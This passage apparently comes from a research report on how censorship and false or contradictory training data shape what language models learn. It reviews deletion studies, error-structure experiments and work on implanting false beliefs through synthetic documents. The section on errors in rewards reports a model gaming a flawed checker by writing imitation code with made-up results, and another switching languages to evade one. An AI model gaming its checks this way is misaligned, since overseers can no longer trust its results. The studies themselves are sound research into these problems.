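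By the formula above, equal deletion rates leave the balance of opinion unchanged. If 60% of the original posts about the Fuzhou bombings blamed the government, about 60% of the remaining posts would too, and the learner would have a fifth as many posts to learn from. But posts that condemn the bomber and posts that sympathise with him are both evidence that the bombings happened, so deleting both kinds removes that evidence.

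If the censor removes every mention of an event and nobody has published a denial, the learner has no evidence about the event, and the bounds on any question about it run from 0 to 100%. A person can say that she doesn't know, but a model trained to continue text may produce an answer based on similar events elsewhere. If a model declines to answer, the text may be missing from its training data, or its developers may have trained it to refuse after pretraining. If an official denial stays online while the censor removes everything else about the event, the learner finds a false majority instead.

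Censors also delete some falsehoods, so a reader can't assume that whatever they remove is true. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy salt. Censors deleted many of the posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the state.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argue for a more cautious version of the claim that censors tolerate criticism. They point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns that invited criticism of proposed policies. Tolerance of invited criticism is weak evidence that censors tolerate uninvited criticism.

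Censors also seem to apply a different rule to long essays. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) examines a leaked database from a website that republished intellectual writing between 2000 and 2020. State regulators had ordered the removal of 5,406 of its 144,280 articles. They tended to target writing that contradicted official accounts of national policy, history or values, which deleted one side of a dispute. Training data drawn from the remaining articles would overrepresent the official position on those subjects, even if every author was sincere.

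Fewer than 4% of the articles on the website disappeared, but a loss this small overall can include nearly every article on one subject. If all 5,406 missing articles had belonged to a subject with 6,000 articles, that subject would have lost 90% of them. A corpus that combines blogs, essays and encyclopedias may also be subject to several deletion rules.

### How deletion becomes visible

The surest evidence of deletion comes from comparing what is available with a list of what should exist. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, made such a list by writing the posts themselves. In 2013 they submitted 1,200 posts to 100 Chinese social media sites and recorded what happened to each. The sites held 40% for review before publication, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all the posts were never visible to outside observers.

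This exposed a weakness in their earlier study, which could include only posts that had appeared online. If the review process had favoured one kind of post, the earlier figures could have been misleading. The experiment still supported the original conclusion. Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than other posts, while whether a post supported the government made no consistent difference. The review process relied on crude keyword matching and held back slightly more posts that praised the government than criticised it.

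Websites sometimes leave a partial record of what was deleted. King and colleagues found pages with notices that the content had been deleted or was under investigation. A program that collects web text could count these notices and estimate the share of text that is missing. A website can also give a false reason for a deletion. According to Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, Beijing Normal University in 2026 deleted the account of a student publication that had covered labour rights and migrant workers. Between 600 and 700 articles disappeared, and the platform listed the account as "voluntarily closed", which former members disputed.

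Text captured before its removal is more useful than a list because it shows what the missing documents contained. The leaked database gave researchers this text, since the website had kept the full articles it took down. Even a small sample can help. If the reader in the strike example recovered 50 of the 882 deleted reports at random and all 50 confirmed the strike, she could be 95% confident that at least 94% of the deleted reports did. The lower bound on the original share of confirmations would then rise from 1.8% to about 85%.

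A program has to collect posts quickly to capture the ones that censors delete. In the cases that King and colleagues followed most closely, censors made the vast majority of their deletions within 24 hours. A program that visited the same pages a week later would collect mostly the posts that censors had left up.

An uncensored parallel source can substitute when nobody has a list or a copy. Jason Q. Ng's *Who's the Boss?*, a 2013 study for Citizen Lab, compared the Chinese-language Wikipedia with two encyclopedias based in mainland China, Hudong and Baidu Baike. Each mainland encyclopedia had more than 5 million articles, while the Chinese Wikipedia had about 700,000, so a subject that appeared only on Wikipedia needed an explanation. Gaps in these encyclopedias can affect more than their readers, because language software learns word associations from this kind of text.

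Ng's program looked up 5,143 keywords, a mix of popular and politically sensitive subjects. It found a match for 3,539 on Hudong and 3,600 on Baidu Baike. Neither encyclopedia returned an article for "June 4 incident", the Chinese name for the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, or for Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform.

Roughly 30% of the keywords had no match on each site, but this is not a deletion rate. The keywords without a match also included parallel computing, gas planets and a Taiwanese baseball player. Many contributors to the Chinese Wikipedia live in Taiwan and write about people and places that may not interest mainland readers. They also use different names for some things. The program reported the film *500 Days of Summer* missing from both encyclopedias, but Ng found it there under another title.

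Article length was another clue. Wikipedia's article on Ai Weiwei had more than 20,000 characters, compared with about 3,500 on Hudong and 2,000 on Baidu Baike, although Baidu's articles in the sample were longer on average than Wikipedia's. Citizen Lab acknowledges that even this difference might reflect greater interest in him abroad. Hudong provided stronger evidence by blocking edits to certain pages and calling them "sensitive entries" in one of its error messages.

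Even if the gap is real, the government, the company or the volunteers who write the articles might have caused it. The effect on a learner is the same whichever it was, but knowing the cause would help predict what else is missing. Comparing many articles would be more informative than arguing over one. If politically sensitive subjects from Taiwan were missing much more often than Taiwanese pop singers and railway stations, differences in local interest would be a poor explanation.

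### Text that nobody wrote

People leave some true statements unwritten because they expect a censor to delete them or the police to visit. Suppose 100 residents watch the police break up a strike. Eighty disapprove and keep quiet, and the other 20 post accounts that praise the police. All 20 accounts may describe the events accurately, but the sample is skewed, so a learner would infer that the town supported the police.

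Self-censorship has the same effect on proportions as deletion, but it leaves no copy to capture and no entry on a list. Worst-case bounds also require an estimate of how many people would otherwise have written, perhaps from an anonymous survey. King and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss self-censorship and expect the unseen discussions to include those that matter most to the government.

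Censorship can spread to other subjects when it targets authors. On a website that published intellectual writing, censors removed everything by certain authors. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* finds that the main predictor of this treatment was a record of derogatory attacks on the Communist Party's supreme leaders. A learner loses those authors' work on every subject, including articles that no censor would have objected to. Other writers who see this have a reason to avoid writing about the leaders at all.

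An omission is hard to interpret even when somebody notices it. In 2026 the Hong Kong news outlet InMedia told readers that harassing messages had disrupted its coverage of hearings into a fire that killed 168 people. Lingua Sinica reports that, according to the commentator Fung Hei-kin, no mainstream outlet in the city covered the harassment over the next four days. Fung took this as a sign of fear, but the coverage would also have been missing if editors had thought the story too minor to print.

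## Language models trained on contradictory answers

On any single question, a language model minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers in the corpus. But a corpus contains many related questions, and what a model learns from some might help it reject false answers to others. Krestnikov tested this by training transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each came with one correct and one false solution.

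The main corpora contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. In the random version, each false solution contained an unpredictable mistake, such as simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$ instead of $2x+15$. In the coherent version, all false solutions to a given type of problem followed the same wrong rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$.

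According to noisy-label theory, a learner that looks for the rule with the fewest conflicts should find the correct procedure when errors are random, because that procedure fits half of the solutions and every false one fits far fewer. When the errors follow a coherent false rule, the true and false procedures each fit half of the solutions, so the relative signal strength is zero and the corpus gives the learner no reason to prefer one over the other.

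### A fair baseline

Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the correct solution and to one false solution. Pair accuracy is the percentage of these comparisons in which the correct solution gets the higher probability. Krestnikov points out that this test favours the correct solution whenever an error can take several forms.

Suppose a problem has ten possible false answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50%. With no information about which error is more likely, it gives each false answer 5%. The correct answer is therefore ten times as likely as any one false answer, although the model has only copied the proportions in its corpus.

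Krestnikov's fairer measure compares the correct answer with all the false ones together. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ false ones, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}.$$

The sum covers every false answer the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. In the example, the share is $0.5/(0.5 + 10 \times 0.05)$, or 50%. A model that had memorised which false answer the corpus contained would put all its false-answer probability on that one answer and would also score 50%. A share above 50% therefore means the model gives the truth more probability than its frequency in the corpus would justify.

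### Random errors and coherent false rules

The table shows percentages averaged over four training runs at each model size. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share of the truth | Coherent rule: share of the truth | Coherent rule: share when answers have equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
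| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the false answers were random errors, the largest model gave the truth 59.0% of the probability, 9 points above chance. Its pair accuracy was 37 points above chance, which overstated its real preference for the truth about fourfold. By share of probability, the fairer measure, the smaller models did not favor the truth at all, even though their pair accuracy looked impressive.

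Small models also spread probability over answers that never appeared in their training text. This lowers their scores, so the low scores do not mean that the small models favoured falsehood. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect with a related arithmetic corpus that contained no false solutions, where a perfect model would score 100%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7% and the 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1%.

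In a second corpus, each problem had a single solution, either correct or false. The share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters, close to the first result, but the advantage already appeared at 12 million. The effect is therefore well supported at 86 million parameters, though the size at which it begins depends on the corpus.

The truth had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, slightly below the baseline. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false answers being about half a character shorter on average. A model scores an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its characters, so shorter answers tend to score higher. About half of the shortfall disappeared when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length.

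Noisy-label theory predicts the near tie. The 9-point advantage against random errors goes beyond the theory, which predicts the most common answer but not whether a language model will give that answer more often than it appears in the training corpus.

The models' output tests that theory more directly. When they always chose the most probable next character, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on coherent errors. There was a gap at every model size. Random errors spread the probability of being wrong across many answers, so the correct answer can be the most probable one without having more than half of the total, as in majority voting by chess models.

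Adding more random errors did not remove the advantage either. With four false solutions for every correct one, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct one 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1% of the time. The truth was also in the minority in the scattered bridge corpus, but a reader could still recover it.

### False answers that follow a learnable pattern

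The error in a false answer can vary from problem to problem and still be predictable. Krestnikov added an offset to the result of each multiplication, using the last digit of one number in the problem to choose the offset from a fixed table of ten. For example, the false answer might always be 7 too high when that digit was 3. A model could learn the table from its training text and then predict the false answer to a new problem.

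He ran this test on larger models with a newer architecture, Qwen3, and measured the share on problems that were not in the training text. The baseline is again 50%, or slightly higher because some false answers coincide.

| How the corpus chose the false answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
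| By one coherent rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By one digit of the problem | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. In another version, a fixed formula used all the numbers in the problem, but no model learned it, and the share stayed between 53% and 56%, much as it did with random errors. Errors that follow an exact rule can therefore act like random ones for a learner that cannot discover the rule.

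The shares of 43% to 45% are hard to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the pattern selected. The overall share fell below 50% because the model also put probability on other false answers. The learnable pattern might have moved probability towards false answers or made the model less certain of the correct calculation, but Krestnikov did not save the data needed to distinguish these explanations. The random and patterned corpora also contained different problems, so their difficulty may have differed slightly.

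### When the falsehood is more common

All the coherent results above come from training data in which truth and falsehood were equally frequent. In a test with the 3.5-million-parameter model, Krestnikov made the coherent falsehood more common than the truth and counted how often the model gave it the higher probability. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer.

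| Correct to false solutions | Pairs in which the false answer won |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 52.8% |
| 40/60 | 72.2% |
| 30/70 | 85.3% |
| 20/80 | 90.4% |

The theory predicts this result for a majority falsehood. A learner that always followed the majority would choose the false answer in every pair at 40/60. The small model was less consistent, but its errors moved in the same direction as the corpus. The uniform bridge corpus has a 30/70 split, although the comparison is loose because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem but not when a bridge opened.

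### An exception and several withdrawn claims

One coherent false rule, however, did worse than the truth. It added the same constant to the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest of the working correct. The truth's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, with no difference in length to explain the result. The correct steps that followed may have contributed, but Krestnikov did not test this. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will do as well as the truth.

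The exception also does not explain why random errors do worse. The first version of the paper proposed that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress. Correct arithmetic follows a short set of rules, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A single false rule can be as short as the true rules, so answers that follow it should do as well as correct ones. This account also predicted that falsehoods of intermediate complexity would produce intermediate results.

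Krestnikov had tested that prediction by choosing at random among several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which seemed to confirm the prediction, but the increase came from dividing the false probability between two answers. When all the false answers were included, the true answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

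Another experiment used one false rule but varied the number of constants that a model had to store, from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the truth's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the single false answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all possible false answers.

He withdrew three claims: that the advantage of truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood, that coherent errors beat the truth because they are simpler, and that truth has an advantage over random errors at every model size. The latest version of the paper presents compression, which the experiments did not measure, only as a possible interpretation.

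### Limits of the mathematical corpora

The results come from one researcher, fairly small models and one family of mathematical corpora. The architecture may matter too. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design gave the truth only 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a Qwen3 model of almost the same size.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, he replaced each name with the same substitute throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models of up to 86 million parameters gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. The altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, and too few pairs had equal length to correct for this properly.

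The Wikipedia test with random substitutions was even less informative. When a paragraph contained only one name, there were about 2,800 possible replacements. A model trained on unaltered text assigned only 5.6% of the probability to the correct name when it was compared with all of them, so the test could not detect a preference for truth. The Wikipedia results weakly support the finding on coherent errors and provide no evidence about random ones.

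None of these experiments properly tests a controlled subject within an otherwise accurate corpus. The closest was a small trial that added correct problems from other areas of mathematics to a corpus with coherent errors. Pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56% when the added problems made up a quarter of the mixture, but fell again when they made up half. The corpora had no named sources, deliberate deletions or small verified sets, so the experiments cannot show whether a language model could use the methods in the previous sections to identify copied reports or correct for missing ones.

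### Earlier experiments with imitable errors

Researchers at OpenAI had already found a similar contrast in pretrained models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, to see whether the strong models would copy the mistakes in those labels or use their own knowledge to do better. In an appendix, they varied the kind of mistake while keeping the labels equally accurate.

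In one experiment, a language model converted each question in a science dataset into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict the label from them. The supervisor could use only part of the list, while the student could use all of it, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. The student did little better than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were correct.

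Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to a supervisor's systematic ones, the student roughly matched the supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as the theory would predict.

Full language models showed a related difference. When the labels were reversed on the longest questions, the models quickly learned the mistakes. When labels were reversed at random, accuracy often improved throughout training. The error rate was the same in both cases, but in the first the models could use question length to predict which labels were wrong.

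The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the question itself. Burns and colleagues measured the result with the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct. The average was about 0.2 on the original tasks and 0.002 when the question included the supervisor's answer. An extra training term that encouraged confident answers had raised the average on the original tasks to about 0.8, but raised it to only 0.046 when the question included the supervisor's answer.

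The models were from the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old. They had learned from huge amounts of human text before they saw the false labels, so some of their correct answers may have come from that earlier training. The experiments show how the structure of errors affects training on labels when a model already has knowledge from earlier training, which Krestnikov's models did not have.

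### When a student can correct its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which a student can correct its teacher's systematic mistakes. They call two items neighbours if they are alike in some chosen sense, such as being paraphrases. The student must usually give neighbours the same answer, and the items that the teacher labelled wrongly must have enough neighbours that the teacher labelled correctly.

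Under these conditions, a student that copies one of the teacher's mistakes will tend to get that item's neighbours wrong too. Since those neighbours have correct labels, the student can often fit the labels better by ignoring the mistake.

In the simplest case, where the student always gives neighbours the same answer, the bound is

$$\text{student's error} \;\leq\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

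Here $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate and $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher. The number $c$ measures how well the correctly labelled items connect to the wrongly labelled ones. For example, if $c$ is 0.5, any sufficiently large group containing 40% of the correctly labelled items has neighbours among at least 20% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem requires this only for groups that the student could pick out by its answers.

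The bound guarantees an improvement on the teacher if $d$ is less than $1.5c\alpha$. For a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time, the student must disagree on fewer than 30% of items if $c$ is 1, and fewer than 15% if $c$ is 0.5. A student that corrected every mistake would disagree on at least 20%, so with the weaker connection the bound would not guarantee that it improves on the teacher.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews. Their teacher labelled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it used "horrible" more often. On negative reviews, $c$ was about 0.85 and the teacher was wrong 11% of the time. The student's error rate was at most 4% in all five training runs. On positive reviews, $c$ was about 0.50 and the teacher was wrong 33% of the time. The student's error rate was as high as 35%, so training did not reliably correct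 the teacher's errors on these reviews.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher is right about more than half of the items in each group it considers. A controlled subject can break both conditions, because a false report about a strike has mostly false neighbours. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of theory that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct them.

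### Arithmetic with noisy labels

In more recent arithmetic experiments, networks also tolerated many random errors. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) first trained small transformers on correct sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to longer ones. In one test, the training data also included 19-digit sums, some with random numbers as answers. The model still performed well when up to 80% of those answers were random.

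Training the model on its own answers gave worse results than training it on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. The model's own mistakes tended to be dropped digits or digits that were off by one. This is consistent with systematic errors doing more harm than random ones, although the model always had a large set of correct shorter sums to learn from.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that a network can learn the truth without using it in its answers. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Each sum appeared only once, and up to 80% of the training answers were random errors. A network could not correct these errors by comparing several answers to the same sum, so it had to find a rule that connected the sums.

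At the highest error rate, the networks answered new sums poorly because they had also memorised the errors. Liu and Lu then removed all but the strongest repeating wave pattern from each artificial neuron, and the networks answered new sums almost perfectly. Liu and Lu knew which patterns to look for because mathematicians had worked out the form of a correct solution. A more general method for separating the truth from the memorised errors worked less well.

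In a milder test, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that transformers could memorise a small share of false labels on reasoning tasks while still learning the correct method. Neither experiment shows that a network could learn a coherent false rule and still keep a hidden copy of the truth.

### Errors in rewards

Reinforcement learning offers another test, because a program or model checks each answer during training and rewards the ones it accepts. If the checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, random mistakes multiply the learning signal by

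$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

$J$ is also the denominator in the recovery formula for factory accidents. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in which correct answers are rejected or wrong ones accepted. One analysis predicts that learning slows when $J$ is positive, stops when it is 0 and goes backwards when it is negative. Experiments on writing code matched this prediction, although wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them at the same value of $J$.

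Random mistakes often did surprisingly little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicted slower learning. The formula gives the direction of the effect but does not account for everything that happens in training.

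Systematic mistakes were more dangerous when a model could exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model's accuracy stalled below the level it could reach with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A low error rate at the start did not protect against this, because the model learned to trigger the checker's error more often.

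Rejecting correct answers usually only delayed learning, since the model could find another way to express them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. Egashira and colleagues note that a model could not get around a checker that rejected every answer on a particular subject. They also found that using an accurate checker in a tenth of the training steps largely prevented training from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it in half of them.

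Random errors can be more harmful than systematic ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems whose answer keys were entirely wrong. When the wrong answers came from a language model, the trained model scored 9% lower than one trained on correct keys. When they were random numbers, it performed worse than before training. This does not contradict noisy-label theory, because neither set of keys contained any correct answers from which a learner could recover the truth.

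Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were correct, which had made training look more robust than it was. Several methods for handling noisy rewards gave little benefit when half of the keys contained a language model's mistakes. Some of these methods assume that errors are independent of the question, but these errors depended on it.

The effect of wrong answers can depend on how much pretraining a model has had on the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models, which had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, tolerated many such errors on mathematics problems. Llama models did worse on mathematics once half of the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph problems, which are rare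 in pretraining text. More pretraining on mathematics, followed by training on worked reasoning, enabled a Llama model to learn from noisy rewards where it had previously failed.

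## Prior knowledge and source cues as protection against consistent falsehood

Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch, and when a coherent false rule was as common as the truth, nothing in their training data favored either. A pretrained model is better equipped to handle a new falsehood, because it has already learned many facts that may conflict with it and because most text carries signs of who wrote it. Either the known facts or the signs of authorship could supply the extra information a learner needs to correct a consistent falsehood.

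### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well a model's existing knowledge holds up against thousands of documents that all present the same falsehood as true. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true. A language model then turned each description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. Each document was about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been through post-training. They usually implanted one claim at a time.

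A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so the researchers measured depth of belief in three ways. First, they set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the claim by warning the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a passage, and having a second model argue against it. Third, they used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to check whether the claim looked more like a true statement or a false one. "Belief" here refers to the results of these tests, whether or not models have beliefs as people do.

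Most of the implanted claims scored well on all three measures. Models applied them in related tasks and defended them in arguments. Extra reasoning made almost no difference, even when Slocum and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-32B, to look for contradictions and gave it up to 1,200 tokens to reason. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

### Which falsehoods take hold

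Training on false claims was less effective when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. The table gives an example of each kind of claim, with the results of the strictest probe test.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Claims the probe could not tell from true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | All |
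| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | None |

For this test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for any consistent difference between them. They caution that a probe can detect a claim for reasons unrelated to truth. For instance, the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

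Models usually maintained the subtle errors when questioned, even though the probe could detect them, but easily abandoned the egregious ones. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in egregious claims kept rising with more. Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how successfully training implanted them.

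Existing knowledge therefore protects some facts much better than others. A false law of gravity conflicts with much of what a model has learned about physics, but few other facts depend on whether a golfer changed tours. Few depend on the number of people at a particular demonstration either, so a model would probably have learned little that contradicts a false figure. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues did not test censored subjects.

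*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on a mix of true and false statements about 52 established facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to above 55% when at least 90% were false. Many answers matched neither version, so at an even split the correct answer was probably still slightly more common than the false one. The models' earlier knowledge may have helped in that case, but it did not protect them when a large majority of the statements were false.

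They found that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is hard to reconcile with Slocum and colleagues' finding that basic knowledge was protected. The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to explain the discrepancy.

### Consistency and credibility

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features made the false documents effective. They started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world, referred to the claim vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names, then had a language model improve one feature at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim directly strengthened belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

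Apparent credibility also mattered little. Belief was about the same whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic in other ways. Consistency and direct statement worked best, and a government can easily provide both by sending one script to many newspapers.

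### False facts in a prompt

The same kind of falsehood has a shallower effect in a prompt than in training data. Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best. With that prompt, the model used the claim in its tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false facts inside a marked section of the prompt for Qwen3-8B. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. When it went along with the fact, it almost always mentioned the source. Its internal activity was also more strongly associated with words such as "false" and "wrong" than when the prompt contained no fact.

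They then trained the model on documents about many false facts, placing each fact in the marked section before its document. The model became much more likely to accept facts that had not been part of this training. Its belief rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs implanted by training on documents about the fact itself.

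A claim in a prompt stays separate from the model's prior knowledge, so the model can compare the two. Training on false documents changes the knowledge the model would use for that comparison. Sutradhar and Roger's training may also have taught the model to treat the marked section as reliable, since its contents always agreed with the document that followed. If so, a model can learn to rely on a source for some claims and then rely on it for others.

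### Truthful and untruthful authors

This kind of trust could protect a model if it favoured accurate sources. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to recognise types of author. Writers who are usually right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group authors into truthful and untruthful types, and then answer as an author of one type would.

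To test this, they trained the model Alpaca on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then asked it 164 other questions from the set, about unrelated facts. According to an automatic grader, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Human graders gave lower scores but found the same pattern. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not make the model more truthful.

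The training could not have taught the model the answers to the unrelated questions, so it probably changed which type of author the model imitated. But the improvement may be partly an artifact of TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, the rise from 54% to 59% was within the margin of error.

To examine the role of the corpus, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on equations written by invented authors. Each of the four arithmetic operators had a true meaning and a false one. In one corpus, two authors usually used the true meanings and a third usually used the false ones. The model also saw equations by four new authors, but only for three of the operators. On the fourth operator, the model gave true answers for a new author who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for one who had been false on them.

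In a second corpus, each of the first three authors was truthful about only two operators. The model then gave false answers for the most truthful new author, because the earlier author most similar to this one was wrong about the fourth operator. The corpus still contained true answers for every operator, but they shared no feature that the model could use to identify them.

### Formal style and learned trust

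Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested which features of a text affect whether a model favors its claims when documents conflict. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of personal details, such as a birthplace and an employer. Five passages in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the passages and checked which details it then assigned higher probability.

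| Comparison | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper style over novel style | 63.9% |
| Newspaper style over social media style | 60.7% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper style over scientific reports | 50.3% |

Two Chinese models also favoured newspaper style over social media, by 57.2% and 60.1%. Within the same model family, larger models had a stronger preference.

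Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and, for some of the people, added unattributed biographies that supported one group or the other. The model had no preference when the groups had equal support. When one group had nine times as much support, the model favoured it even for people without supporting biographies. Adding supporting biographies also removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style when support was equal, and reversed it when novels had nine times as much.

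The people were fictional, so neither version of their details was true, and the model's preference could only reflect agreement with other text. Agreement is a reasonable guide to truth when sources make different errors. But a government that writes most of the text on a subject also creates that agreement, and if its text reads like a newspaper, the model's preference for formal style will favour it too.

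Trust can also affect how much a model learns from later documents. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements linking each alias to a person. Every statement began with one of two meaningless strings. Statements with the first string matched the questions and answers about the alias elsewhere in the data, while statements with the second did not.

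The model then trained on new statements carrying one string or the other, with no answers to check them against. It later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the statements about them had carried the reliable string. The effect was small, but it grew with model size and with how consistently the string indicated accuracy. However, when the model had to name the person behind an alias, it did better with a string it had never seen before than with the reliable one, which does not fully fit this pattern.

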